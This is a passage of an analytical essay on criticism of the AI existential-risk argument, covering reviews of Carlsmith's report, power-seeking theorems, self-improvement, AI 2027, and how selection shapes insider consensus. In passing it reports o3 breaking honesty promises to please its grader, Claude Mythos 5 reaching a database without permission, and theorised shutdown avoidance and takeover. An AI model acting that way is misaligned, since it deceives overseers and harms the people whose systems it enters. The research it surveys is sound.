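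Soares based his number on the view that an AI able to do that much damage would very probably be able to kill everyone, so humanity would rarely get a large but survivable warning. If it did, he expected people to waste it, as he thought they had wasted the warning of COVID-19. Carlsmith replied that much smaller nuclear accidents had provoked strong reactions. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he could imagine research bans and even countries threatening to bomb each other's computing centers. Soares conceded that this might be enough but thought such a narrow escape unlikely. Carlsmith was considering a higher number for the fifth premise. Here an insider's criticism pushed him away from the view the superforecasters later took.

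The panel's median doesn't show how sharply forecasters split on the sixth premise, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. In the first round, the ten forecasters labeled "AI expert" had a median of 20%, while the ten of the other eleven who gave a usable number had a median of 96.5%. Knowledge of AI is unlikely to explain such a large difference in what is mostly a moral judgment. Some experts may have been more optimistic about a future run by AI, and others may have misread the question. One expert gave the sixth premise 10% but gave all six together 15%, which is impossible because the probability of all six can't exceed that of the sixth given the other five. Another gave the last two premises 5% and 6%, which limits the probability of all six to at most 0.3%, but put it at 5%.

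The panel's overall figure of 1% is five times the product of its medians. The multiple-stage fallacy might explain this gap, but medians can produce one by themselves. Suppose three people judge two premises. One gives them 100% and 10%, another 10% and 100%, and the third 10% and 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%, but two of the three people put the chance of both at 10%. In the first round, the median overall estimate was 0.3%, which was lower than the product of the medians, about 0.9%.

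Expertise seems to have made little difference to answers on the overall question. The first-round median was about 0.15% for the AI experts and between 0.2% and 0.5% for the others, who gave a few vague answers such as "less than 1%". Individual answers ranged from zero to 15%, or to 20% if we count the answer "20% or around 0%".

Carlsmith said he had updated his views only somewhat. He had read some of the reviews and didn't find their arguments very persuasive. He was also unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions about the distant future, where their record is less proven, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. He was even less inclined to defer on the final premise because he considered it largely a question of ethics.

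These are fair reasons, but someone could use them to dismiss almost any disagreement. Carlsmith noticed this risk and reasoned that if higher numbers from the panel would have made him more confident, lower numbers had to make him at least a little less confident. Neither side moved far, as in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where superforecasters and specialists also debated such questions.

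His reason about track records is now stronger. The panel gave a 12% chance of AGI by 2043 and 40% by 2070, and both now look too low. But those forecasts don't explain the panel's low estimate of the risk, since it gave Carlsmith's timelines premise a higher probability than he did. The panel also gave a 6% chance that, if AGI arrived by 2070, people would lose control of it and go extinct or lose most of their potential by 2200. That is six times its estimate that all six of Carlsmith's premises hold, though the 6% covers another 130 years and any way of losing control.

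Carlsmith also thought that a lot depends on how much weight people give to each consideration, rather than on which considerations they have thought of. Weighing is probably what successful forecasters are best at, and it is hard to put into a written argument. If he is right, a reader could learn something from the panel's numbers even if its reviews contained no new objection. Many of those reviews are public, but four of the forecasters declined to publish theirs, and all four were labeled "AI expert".

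### Who raised what nobody else did

The reviewers closest to the community disagreed with each other as much as they did with anyone else. Soares's estimate is nearly two hundred times Garfinkel's, although both had advised Carlsmith on earlier stages of the work. Four of the five reviewers who thought Carlsmith's 5% estimate was too low were insiders, but insiders also made some of the strongest criticisms that it was too high.

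The reviewers also questioned what counts as an existential catastrophe, which the published lists of objections had not addressed. Aschenbrenner gave the sixth premise a probability of only 50%, partly because an AI that escaped human control might have better values than humans do. Garfinkel gave it 75% and Tarsney 80%. Tarsney thought that in some of these scenarios, people had wrongly refused to give AI systems power. These doubts may have appeared because the reviewers had to assign the premise a probability, whereas a critic writing a list of objections can leave out a step that seems obvious.

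An anonymous reviewer, a software engineer, provided the clearest case of something insiders had missed. Carlsmith had used climate change as an example of a problem that persists long after the first warnings, partly because so many actors contribute to it. He listed several ways the comparison might fail, with help from Garfinkel and from Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders. The engineer raised a further objection, that far more people can emit greenhouse gases than will be able to build advanced AI. This flaw in the comparison is real but modest, because although fewer developers should be easier to coordinate, a single reckless one might still be enough to cause a catastrophe.

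The anonymous computer scientist thought the report neglected the connection between catastrophes that people cause with AI and those that AI causes by itself. A terrorist attack planned with an AI's help might lead governments to impose controls that also prevented an AI takeover. If so, the warnings that Carlsmith hoped for could come from misuse. No other reviewer made this a main objection. The computer scientist also gave the final premise a probability well under 0.1%, apparently after misunderstanding it, and someone had to weed out that error.

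Other objections from outside were less original. Wallace and the software engineer both suggested that developers may have to get better at controlling AI systems to make them more capable. Garfinkel had made much the same argument in his 2020 interview. Thorstad's doubts about instrumental convergence also overlap with Garfinkel's. Levinstein made the simpler point, which no one else emphasized, that humans aren't especially power-seeking. This deserves attention because humans are our only example of highly intelligent agents, though an AI that works harder than any person to reach its goal might not resemble them.

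Kokotajlo's most distinctive argument was that people should defer at least a little to pessimists. If you would put the risk at 1%, but think there is a one in ten chance that someone who says 90% is right, your estimate should be about 10%. Deferring to optimists has a much smaller effect. If you start at 50% and give the same weight to someone who says zero, your estimate falls only to 45%. But the argument works only if you already find the pessimists credible, and insiders have more friends and colleagues who are pessimists. Carlsmith admitted that the people he talked to most were "*heavily* selected for being concerned", and that he was too.

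These comparisons don't support a firm conclusion, partly because at most a handful of the twelve reviewers were clearly outsiders. Two of those were anonymous, so readers can't check their ties to the community. The reviewers also had to be willing to read a long report on the subject. Someone who thought the idea was absurd would probably have said no, if Open Philanthropy had asked them at all.

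### Reviews of AI companies' own risk reports

AI companies have since begun to ask for reviews of reports about their own models. In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. It published two reviews alongside the report, one by an internal team and one by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR agreed with the overall conclusion but disputed some of the reasoning. In 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6.

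Anthropic, like Open Philanthropy, chose who would review its work. It also controlled what the reviewer could see, and only Anthropic knows how it trains and monitors its models. Control over access mattered less in Carlsmith's case because anyone can check whether his premises support his conclusion. METR saw material that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report, so readers have to take some of METR's judgments on trust.

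METR is outside Anthropic but part of the AI safety community. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. Its staff don't depend on sales of Claude, but they may share assumptions with the Anthropic researchers whose work they review, including about which kinds of sabotage to look for.

Reviewers who fear AI do have good reason to look for flaws, though, when a company argues that the risk is low, as Anthropic did. Carlsmith argued that the risk was disturbingly high, so the reviewers with the most reason to look for flaws in his case were skeptics like Thorstad.

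## Have outside academics found flaws that insiders missed?

A reviewer's form leaves little room to develop a new objection, but academics have more room in papers. Comparing the dates of those papers with the dates of insiders' posts and reports gives a rough idea of who raised each objection first. It is only rough because people share drafts and discuss ideas before publishing. Insiders usually raised the objections to instrumental convergence first.

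### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Carlsmith and Grace both argued in prose that agents with very different goals would seek power. Alex Turner, then at Oregon State University, tried to prove a version of the claim. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues studied agents that follow an optimal policy, the rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward.

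In an invented example, a robot can switch itself off for good, or enter a room and stand by the window or by the door. Its designers give one of these three states a reward of 3 per step, another 2 and the third 1. Two of the six possible assignments give the 3 to being off, and the other four make it optimal to stay on. If the room had nine places to stand, staying on would be optimal for nine tenths of the possible assignments.

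Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the rewards it might have:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, if each step counts γ times as much as the step before. The definition of power subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because power concerns the future. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. In the example, if all six assignments are equally likely, being off has a power of 2, the average reward. Being in the room has a power of about 2.67, because the robot can pick the better of two places.

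"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that a state with more options has at least as much power for most reward functions, and that moving toward more options tends to be optimal. "Most" here means that if you take any reward function and swap the rewards between states in every possible way, at least as many of the swapped versions will favor having more options as will favor having fewer. A robot that shuts down has no options left, so avoiding shutdown is usually optimal.

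Turner and colleagues conjectured but did not prove that such agents would also gather resources at everyone else's expense. They cautioned that their results "do not mathematically prove that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power". Turner had already corrected himself once, in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, where he called an early result linking power-seeking and instrumental convergence "a bit tautological".

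Turner and Tadepalli then dropped the assumption that agents act optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) covers any decision-making method that someone can redirect toward different outcomes by changing a setting, such as the reward function.

### Limits that insiders found early

In an online debate about the first theorems, another alignment researcher told Turner that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. The researcher argued that a human who was optimal at spreading genes would probably be born knowing vast amounts, and that imagining such a person doesn't help predict what real people do. Turner answered that a simplified model is a reasonable place to start, like a physicist's spherical cow. He later added a note saying he had been very wrong and that ignoring this point was "a serious error".

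Other forum users found problems with the mathematics. The theorems require one set of options to contain a copy of another, and this can fail when chance is involved. For example, in a version of Pac-Man where the ghost moves randomly, a player who survives the next move can't be sure of reaching any particular ending. The proof that most reward functions favor surviving that move therefore doesn't apply. Turner disputed many of the criticisms but agreed that the paper should explain more clearly when the theorems hold.

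The results also depend on how the modeler describes the world. If the model's states record every button the agent has pressed, including buttons that do nothing, a robot that is off has as many distinct futures as one that is on. Staying on then no longer gives it more power. One participant in these debates made this point about any environment of the kind Turner studied.

Turner himself was drawing a different lesson from his theorems by September 2021. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he called maximizing an objective "an unnatural or improper frame" for getting the behavior people want from a powerful AI.

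### Gallow's agent with random desires

In June 2023, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow posted a draft titled *Instrumental Convergence?* on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment researchers. A philosophy journal published the finished article, *Instrumental divergence*, in April 2024.

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. He assumes for the sake of argument that her desires are drawn at random from everything an agent could want, and asks what she is likely to do. If she has two options, her desires are as likely to favor one as the other. He finds that she does have some biases when she has more options or makes a series of decisions. Only one of them, a tendency to preserve her own desires, is on the usual list of goals that very different agents are supposed to share.

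Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. Suppose our uncertainty about how much she likes each outcome follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Our uncertainty about the expected value of an action A then has standard deviation

σ × √(Σ P(W)²)

where P(W) is the probability that A leads to outcome W. For an action with one certain outcome, this is σ. For a coin flip between two outcomes it is about 0.71σ, because a very good outcome will often be averaged with a mediocre one. If Sia can choose one certain action or either of two coin flips, all with different outcomes, she picks the certain action about 37% of the time and each coin flip about 32% of the time.

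She also tends to keep her options open. Suppose someone offers her five different prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. The first prize is her favorite only one time in five, so she waits on the first day with probability 80%. She will also often avoid changing her desires, because her present self can expect to like her later choices more if her desires stay the same.

But an agent can be biased toward having more choices without being biased toward survival. Gallow has Sia, whose desires are random, choose between a safe option that ends the game and Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she survives. She is more likely to play roulette because it can lead to many more choices.

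Gallow also thinks people move too quickly from "power would be useful" to "the agent will seek power". Being a billionaire might help him pursue his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and might not work. An agent that wants only to bring you milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and gather resources. He concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains some truth but is "mostly false".

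Insiders had suspected something like this before Gallow. In the early debate, Turner said he shared the intuition that goals drawn at random from preferences over entire histories of the universe might not lead to instrumental convergence. Gallow made a real contribution by turning that guess into a set of proofs.

Turner's answer at the time is still a good reply to Gallow. People don't give machines random goals. They usually write simple reward functions that let a system keep earning points, and a system that lasts longer and has more resources can earn more. Claude Mythos 5's search for money and accounts during a security exercise fits this account better than it fits Sia. Gallow assumed random desires only because defenders of the thesis say we can't predict what a superintelligence will want. He ends by asking for empirical work on what AI systems will want.

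Other philosophers have disputed the one item on the usual list that Gallow accepted, that an agent will tend to preserve its desires. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that has dropped a goal isn't failing to pursue anything it wants. But if someone offers to change an agent's goals tomorrow, the agent still has its old goals today, and they give it a reason to refuse.

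### Thorstad's bank robbery and Dreamland

Thorstad, who gave the lowest estimate of any reviewer of Carlsmith's report, has written the most detailed criticism of the theorems. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he points out that someone can want power without wanting unlimited power. Money would help him reach many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To get from power-seeking to catastrophe, one has to show that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, and no theorem shows this.

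In June 2023, Thorstad and Gallow both distinguished between finding power useful and pursuing it, in a blog post and a draft published eleven days apart. Grace had made a closely related point in August 2022, when she doubted that most goals would make taking over the world worth the trouble.

Thorstad's criticism of an older model shows a difficulty that an outsider can underrate. In 2015, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares described an agent that divides the universe into regions and moves resources out of regions it cares little about. Thorstad replies that the designers could give the region containing humans a large weight. That works in the model, where someone types in the weights as numbers. But nobody knows how to set such a weight reliably in a system that learns its goals through training, and this is a large part of what worries insiders. Thorstad allows that choosing the right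 rewards may be hard, but says that defenders have to argue that it is, which they have done elsewhere, though not in that model.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026), a later version of his argument, has a more original example. It replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. Suppose Dreamland has five places where the robot can count sheep, and the room still has two places to stand. The best of the seven states is in Dreamland for five sevenths of the possible reward assignments. By the same reasoning that predicted robots would resist shutdown, most robots should now enter Dreamland and stay there forever.

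If that prediction is right, developers have an easy way to make AI safe. But a sensible robot might not care how many sheep-counting states we drew, in which case drawing shutdown as a single state doesn't tell us much about shutdown either. Someone could reasonably reply that most useful goals concern the world outside the robot, which it can't affect from Dreamland any more than when it is off. But that reply depends on a claim about which goals AI systems will have, and the theorem was supposed to work without one. Thorstad's example is clearer than the one about recording every button, but it illustrates the same underlying objection, which insiders had already discussed.

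Thorstad also doubts that we can learn anything about how an agent will behave by swapping its rewards. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a villain, but he couldn't easily have become that villain. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more villainous swaps without making him any more dangerous. Belrose and Pope had made a similar objection to counting arguments in February 2024.

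Thorstad's evidence that AI systems will have decent values is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked if it would give every living person tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave good moral reasons. But the late version of o3 in Højmark and colleagues' experiment usually broke its promise to be honest when it believed its grader rewarded finishing the task, so a model that can explain why something is wrong may still do it. Thorstad's 2024 paper was more careful and treated moral understanding and moral motivation as separate questions.

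### Turner's change of mind

Turner rejected common uses of arguments like his own before Thorstad's working paper appeared in November 2024. In March, Turner (2024) wrote in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* that counting arguments provide essentially no evidence that ordinary language models will scheme. He had written two papers on counting arguments and joked that he was "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments". He also regretted spending thousands of hours on power-seeking theorems.

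Turner blamed a confusion about reward. Textbooks describe reinforcement learning as training an agent to maximize reward, and he thought he and others had taken this too literally. In the methods he had in mind, reward mainly controls how strongly each experience changes the network. A trained model may therefore learn behaviors that earned reward without having reward as its goal.

Turner published this nine months after Gallow's draft, but he seems to have reached it by a different route, since his post began as a memo inspired by a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay. He still worried about people misusing AI or deliberately turning it into an agent with large-scale projects.

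Other insiders accepted some of this. In the comments on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, one agreed that scaling up language models and adding a little training on human feedback probably wouldn't produce a schemer, but put the chance closer to 5% than 0.1%. Another asked about training AI systems for a very long time to achieve difficult outcomes. Turner conceded that this could be a very bad idea, because training for agency might well produce it.

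That concession matters more now than the original claim. The late version of o3 had much more of this training than the early one, and it responded far more strongly to what it believed its grader wanted. Turner was right that the theorems don't predict this, but he also wrote that nobody had ever trained a system that intentionally seeks reward. The o3 results make that claim much harder to believe about later models.

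### Wise enough to win, too foolish to reflect

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, published in the journal Ratio in 2022, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon asked whether the argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. People who argue that AI will surpass us usually mean general intelligence, which includes the ability to think about what is worth doing, but when they argue that a very intelligent system could want nothing but paperclips, they mean only skill at reaching a given goal. A system with general intelligence could reconsider its goal, and Müller and Cannon doubt that a system with only that skill could outwit humanity.

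Thorstad calls this the "wise fool problem" and notes that Richard Loosemore raised a version of it in 2014 and Ben Goertzel in 2015. Both were AI researchers, and Goertzel had once worked with Yudkowsky's institute, so it is hard to say whether insiders or outsiders raised it first.

The best reply is that being able to reconsider a goal doesn't mean you will give it up. One participant in a forum discussion of the paper remarked that humans can reason about ethics and have still done terrible things when they had absolute power. A system could also be very good at science, persuasion and planning without asking if its goal is worthwhile. Müller and Cannon's objection shows that defenders need to say which abilities they mean, but some set of abilities could still be dangerous. In the forum discussion, the two philosophers presented their conclusion modestly, saying they had looked for a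 sound version of the argument and hadn't found one.

### How quickly AI could improve itself

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a 2025 philosophy journal article, Thorstad disputes the idea that AI would improve itself faster and faster. His main objection is that good ideas become harder to find. By one well-known estimate, doubling the density of computer chips now takes about eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

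Whether AI progress speeds up or slows down can depend on how much harder each advance is than the last. Suppose the first doubling of an AI's abilities takes a year. Each doubling lets it do research twice as fast, but the next one requires k times as much work, so it takes k/2 times as long. If k is 1.5, the doublings take 1 year, 0.75 years, 0.56 years and so on, and infinitely many of them would fit into four years. If k is 3, they take 1 year, 1.5 years and 2.25 years, and growth slows down.

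Thorstad gives reasons to expect k to be large, but someone has to measure it. AI developers can also run more copies of a system, so the amount of research may grow faster than the system's speed alone suggests. Insiders had been arguing for years about the speed of self-improvement. Hanson debated it with Yudkowsky long before Thorstad wrote, Garfinkel expressed doubt in 2018 that there would be a sudden jump, and Grace included it among her objections.

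The same arithmetic caused a problem for AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over most AI research within a few years. One part of the supporting timeline model extrapolated the length of tasks AI can complete. In one version, each doubling of that length took 10% less time than the one before.

A physicist who writes under the name titotal pointed out in June 2025 that such a curve reaches infinity on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes a time T, all the doublings together take

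T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10T

however capable AI is at the start. For example, if T is six months, twenty doublings take about 53 months and thirty take about 57. An AI that starts a thousand times further behind would therefore arrive less than five months later. The assumption about acceleration largely determines the answer, and the data on current abilities hardly matter.

Lifland, who had also reviewed Carlsmith's report, accepted some of titotal's criticisms and corrected the published description of the model. He still thought that progress could plausibly accelerate in this way. More than a hundred people had reportedly given feedback on the scenario before publication. Many of them probably read the story and not the model, so this doesn't prove that a hundred insiders missed the flaw. But a sympathetic reader has little reason to check the equations behind a conclusion that seems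 about right. titotal's criticism also doesn't affect the basic case, which doesn't depend on a particular date.

### How quickly AI changes the world

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, question an assumption that neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano challenged. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes progress in AI methods from turning those methods into products and getting people to use them. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators are careful.

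They also distinguish capability from power. A system may be very good at something without having the authority or resources to do much with that ability, and people can decide how much of either to give it.

Insiders had covered part of this. Grace makes much the same point about intelligence and power by comparing a Stone Age genius with an ordinary modern American, and Bergal's interviewees expected people to fix problems gradually. But Grace's list barely covers how slowly hospitals, courts and factories adopt new tools. Of all the outside objections, this one adds the most to what insiders had listed.

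The argument that slow adoption reduces risk applies better to some risks than to others. If people lose control gradually, by handing over one job after another, slow adoption gives them more time to notice and change course. But an AI system can break into people's computers whether or not they have adopted it. Claude Mythos 5, for example, got into a security company's database without permission. That harm was small, but slow adoption did nothing to prevent it.

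Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but still argue that people and organizations will determine how quickly it has effects. Someone could accept this argument and still worry about the minority of harms that don't depend on adoption.

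### Popular rebuttals that don't hold up

Outsiders have also made much weaker arguments, and these tend to get more attention. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues reconstructed three that often appear in newspapers and interviews, and concluded that all three fall short.

The best-known criticism is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. Critics say it feeds hype, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, and draws politicians toward imaginary problems. Swoboda and colleagues looked for evidence of each effect and found little. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than fear of extinction does. California's governor signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk, the opposite of what the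 critics would predict. Swoboda and colleagues grant that some distraction is possible, since attention to one problem can sometimes reduce attention to another.

Another argument is that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, greedy or badly informed, so we should address those failings rather than study scenarios about superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues answer that we may need to study the extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter most. If critics stretch "human failings" to cover every possible cause of a disaster, their claim becomes true but useless.

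These two arguments are about where to put attention and money. AI could still be as dangerous as insiders fear even if both were right, so refuting them does little to show that it is.

The remaining argument does attack a step of the case. Its supporters say that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI, by declining to build it, keeping it away from weapons, or switching it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the simplest version, "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues reply that people may not recognize a dangerous system before they finish it, and that competing companies have reasons to play down the risk. They also argue that a superintelligence could hack into whatever it needs and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to shut it down.

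The reply about recognizing danger is convincing, since Anthropic's own tests gave no warning of the PyPI incident. But the rest of their answer assumes a system that can anticipate everything people might do. Christiano and Yudkowsky were arguing about whether such a system would exist before people had learned to be careful from weaker ones. Shah's version of the argument, in which people learn from smaller failures, is harder to dismiss than Pinker's, so anyone who judges outside criticism by its most popular examples will underrate it. Swoboda and colleagues wrote that academics had published hardly any rigorous criticism, and named Müller and Cannon as an exception. By then Gallow's article and Thorstad's working paper were also available.

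### Which objections were new, and how far outside their authors were

Several of these authors had ties to the community they were criticizing. The Center for AI Safety's *Dmitri Gallow* page lists his work on instrumental convergence, which he began as a fellow there. The center works to reduce risks from AI, so it funded one of the most rigorous critiques of an argument for the importance of its own work. Gallow also thanks its director, Dan Hendrycks, for comments, and he presented the work at an effective altruism conference in Melbourne.

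Thorstad's criticism of the theorems appeared in the working paper series of the Global Priorities Institute, where he had been a fellow until 2023. The paper by Southan, Ward and Semler also came from a project there. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper on popular arguments, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, so one of the people judging those rebuttals had a professional stake in the result. Müller had earlier surveyed AI experts with Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book made instrumental convergence famous, and titotal regularly posts on the Effective Altruism Forum.

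Narayanan and Kapoor are the clearest outsiders, and they made the objection that insiders had covered least. Longino would predict this, though one case can't establish a pattern. The others had mostly read the insiders' work and were responding to it, which helped them understand the argument but also led them to the same weak points. The heavy overlap in the table below therefore can't be used to estimate how many flaws remain by capture-recapture.

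In the table, "inside" includes people who are only partly insiders, such as Hanson. Each date is that of the earliest clear statement discussed here.

| Flaw | Inside statement | Outside statement | Response from insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems about optimal agents may not describe trained ones | Early forum debate with Turner | Thorstad, 2024 | Turner came to agree |
| The theorems depend on how one describes the agent's options | Early forum debate | Thorstad's Dreamland, 2026 | Turner defended the theorems but agreed to clarify when they apply |
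| Random goals lead to few of the expected behaviors | Turner, as a guess, in the early debate | Gallow, 2023, with proofs | Real goals aren't random |
| Wanting power isn't wanting total power | Grace, 2022 | Thorstad, 2024 | Hard objectives may still require dangerous steps |
| The argument uses "intelligence" in two senses | Goertzel, 2015, partly inside | Loosemore, 2014; Müller and Cannon, 2022 | Mostly rejected, since a system can reflect on a goal and keep it |
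| Self-improvement may slow down | Hanson, then Garfinkel, 2018 | Thorstad, 2025 | Accepted as an open question |
| Society adopts new technology slowly | Only in part, by Grace, 2022 | Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Disputed, and less relevant to systems that act without permission |
| AI 2027's accelerating curve reaches infinity on a fixed date | None before publication that is publicly known | titotal, 2025, partly inside | Lifland corrected the description but defended acceleration |

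## Who stays long enough to become an inside critic?

Few people without ties to the AI safety community have written rigorous criticism of the case for AI risk. This may be because the case is hard to fault, or because the people who find it least believable moved on to other work long before they knew enough to criticize it well.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere argued for the second explanation in a 2023 essay on why very high estimates of the risk made him uneasy. He thought a small, intelligent community had spent a lot of time producing convincing arguments about AGI, and that no community had spent as much time looking for counterarguments. He was hardly an outsider himself, since he put the chance of doom at around 10% and was mainly arguing with people who put it at 80%.

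The essay quotes a casual discussion among members of Samotsvety, Sempere's forecasting group. Someone who hears the case for AI risk and puts the chance below one in a million probably won't spend years as a dissident in the field. If you asked such people as they left what was wrong with the argument, they would probably give weak answers, and believers would have good replies. But if you could make them work on their objections for years, the result might compete with the best that believers have written, which would mean that nobody has bothered to write the strongest case against AI risk.

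The forecasters saw the same pattern among Christian apologists and Marxists, who have answers to every common objection and find that their opponents have never heard their best arguments. Even a fair-minded visitor might conclude that the apologists were winning, because far more people work full-time defending Christianity than attacking it.

The best-known inside skeptics have also come through this filter. Garfinkel and Shah, both mentioned in the discussion, doubted parts of the standard story but still thought AI was a very big deal. People placed these two at the skeptical end of the debate, which one forecaster took as a sign of how far the debate was from ordinary educated opinion.

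### How selection can produce a consensus

Suppose 1,000 capable people hear the basic case for AI risk, and 100 of them find it plausible. Half of those 100 study it properly, but only 1% of the other 900 do. Each year after that, 10% of the remaining sympathizers and 30% of the remaining skeptics leave, and nobody replaces them.

| Stage | Find the case plausible | Find it implausible | Share who find it plausible |
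|---|---|---|---|
| Hear the case | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Study it | 50 | 9 | 85% |
| Still involved after five years | about 30 | 1 or 2 | 95% |

Nobody in this example changes their mind, so a poll of the 59 people who know the subject well would find 85% of them on one side whether the argument was good or bad. A newcomer who saw that result might wrongly conclude that the argument persuades people who study it.

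In the survey of 111 AI experts, the least concerned were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. That result fits this example and persuasion equally well. To tell the two apart, we would need to know what the experts thought before they started reading about AI safety.

The estimates people give may also reflect selection. A commenter on Sempere's essay noticed that many people put the risk near 5% but hardly anyone says 0.1% or 0.001%, although the question seems uncertain enough to allow such numbers. Two of the twelve people who reviewed Carlsmith's report at Open Philanthropy's request gave figures below 0.001%, though one had apparently misunderstood a premise. Some people with very low estimates will explain their reasons if asked but may not volunteer them.

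### Leaving at different steps

The economist Philip Trammell described a subtler version of this effect in a blog post that Sempere recommended. Noosphere89 (2025) reposted the central passage on LessWrong in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*

Trammell imagines people who come across an unusual claim, such as that AI safety research is the best use of charitable money, or that Sikhism is true. They hear a first round of arguments and judge its strength accurately on average, but each with some random error. Those who aren't convinced enough leave. The others explain their remaining objections and hear a second round, and so on. After a few rounds, most of the people still talking are believers, because the later arguments reached only people who had liked the earlier ones.

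A long argument makes this more misleading. Suppose the case has six steps, like Carlsmith's, and everyone has an 80% chance of accepting each step they reach. Of 1,000 people, 200 leave at the first step, 160 at the second, and so on, until 262 accept the conclusion. Of the 328 who reach the last step, 80% accept the conclusion. Whichever step a skeptic rejects, 80% of the people who consider that step accept it.

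Nearly three quarters of the original thousand rejected the argument at some point. Believers can still truthfully say that most people who have followed the whole argument accept it, and that each critic's objection looks wrong to almost everyone who knows the reply.

Sempere had heard enthusiasts say that every newcomer has a personal reason for rejecting their theory of how AI leads to doom, so they can convince each one by discussing that reason. In each conversation, a newcomer with one objection faces a community that has had practice answering all of them. Sempere would rather see all the evidence for and against the theory in one place and weigh it together.

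Noosphere89 also quotes a writer who thought that a bad early step in an argument could protect the later ones from criticism. Some fraudsters send emails so implausible that only the most trusting people reply, so they don't have to deal with anyone who would catch on later. Similarly, a movement that begins with an implausible claim will hear fewer objections to its later claims, even if nobody in it means to deceive. People who reject an early premise have little reason to think about the last one. This may be part of why hardly anyone had questioned Carlsmith's final premise, that a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe, before reviewers had to put a number on it in a form.

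Trammell expected that most people chosen at random would not be persuaded if they had to hear out all the arguments for such a claim. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report are the closest thing to that group, since they had agreed to assess all six premises. Their median estimate was 1%. But they were not a random sample, and they accepted the first three premises more readily than Carlsmith did, so they hardly behaved like people who would have stopped listening at the start.

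Raemon, a LessWrong user, replied to Noosphere89 that critics had engaged with the arguments, but badly. Raemon had been wary of a complicated case that a clever arguer could make sound true. Over about four years Raemon became convinced, partly by reading rebuttals, including Hanson's, that seemed to miss the main points. But on Trammell's account, most rebuttals would be poor even if the case were wrong, because the people who could have written better ones lost interest. Raemon's stronger evidence is that some newer critics had addressed most of the real points, and their objections still didn't seem to Raemon to add up to a reason not to worry.

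### The believers in philosophy of religion

A similar pattern appears among philosophers. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2009 PhilPapers Survey, about 15% of the philosophers in the main sample accepted or leaned toward theism, and 73% accepted or leaned toward atheism. Among specialists in the philosophy of religion, about 72% favored theism and 19% atheism.

The philosopher Helen De Cruz asked specialists why they had gone into the field and found that many had done so because of their faith. That supports selection as a large part of the explanation, though the specialists might also know something that other philosophers don't.

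Theists outnumber atheists 3.8 to 1 among the specialists but are outnumbered 5 to 1 in the main sample. If selection explained the whole difference and nobody had changed their mind, a theist would have to be about 19 times as likely as an atheist to specialize in the philosophy of religion. In the invented example, sympathizers were 50 times as likely as skeptics to study AI risk. If we use 19 instead, 24 skeptics study the subject alongside the 50 sympathizers, who still make up 68% of the total, up from 10% of the original group.

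In one respect, selection could be stronger in AI safety than in the philosophy of religion. A tenured philosopher who stops believing in God can keep teaching the subject, and may write excellent criticism of theism for decades. AI safety researchers have largely built their own institutions outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by doing this they lost some of academia's strengths as well as its baggage. Someone who works for an organization that exists to reduce AI risk has an obvious reason to leave if they stop believing in the risk, even if their colleagues treat them kindly.

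### What disagreement costs insiders

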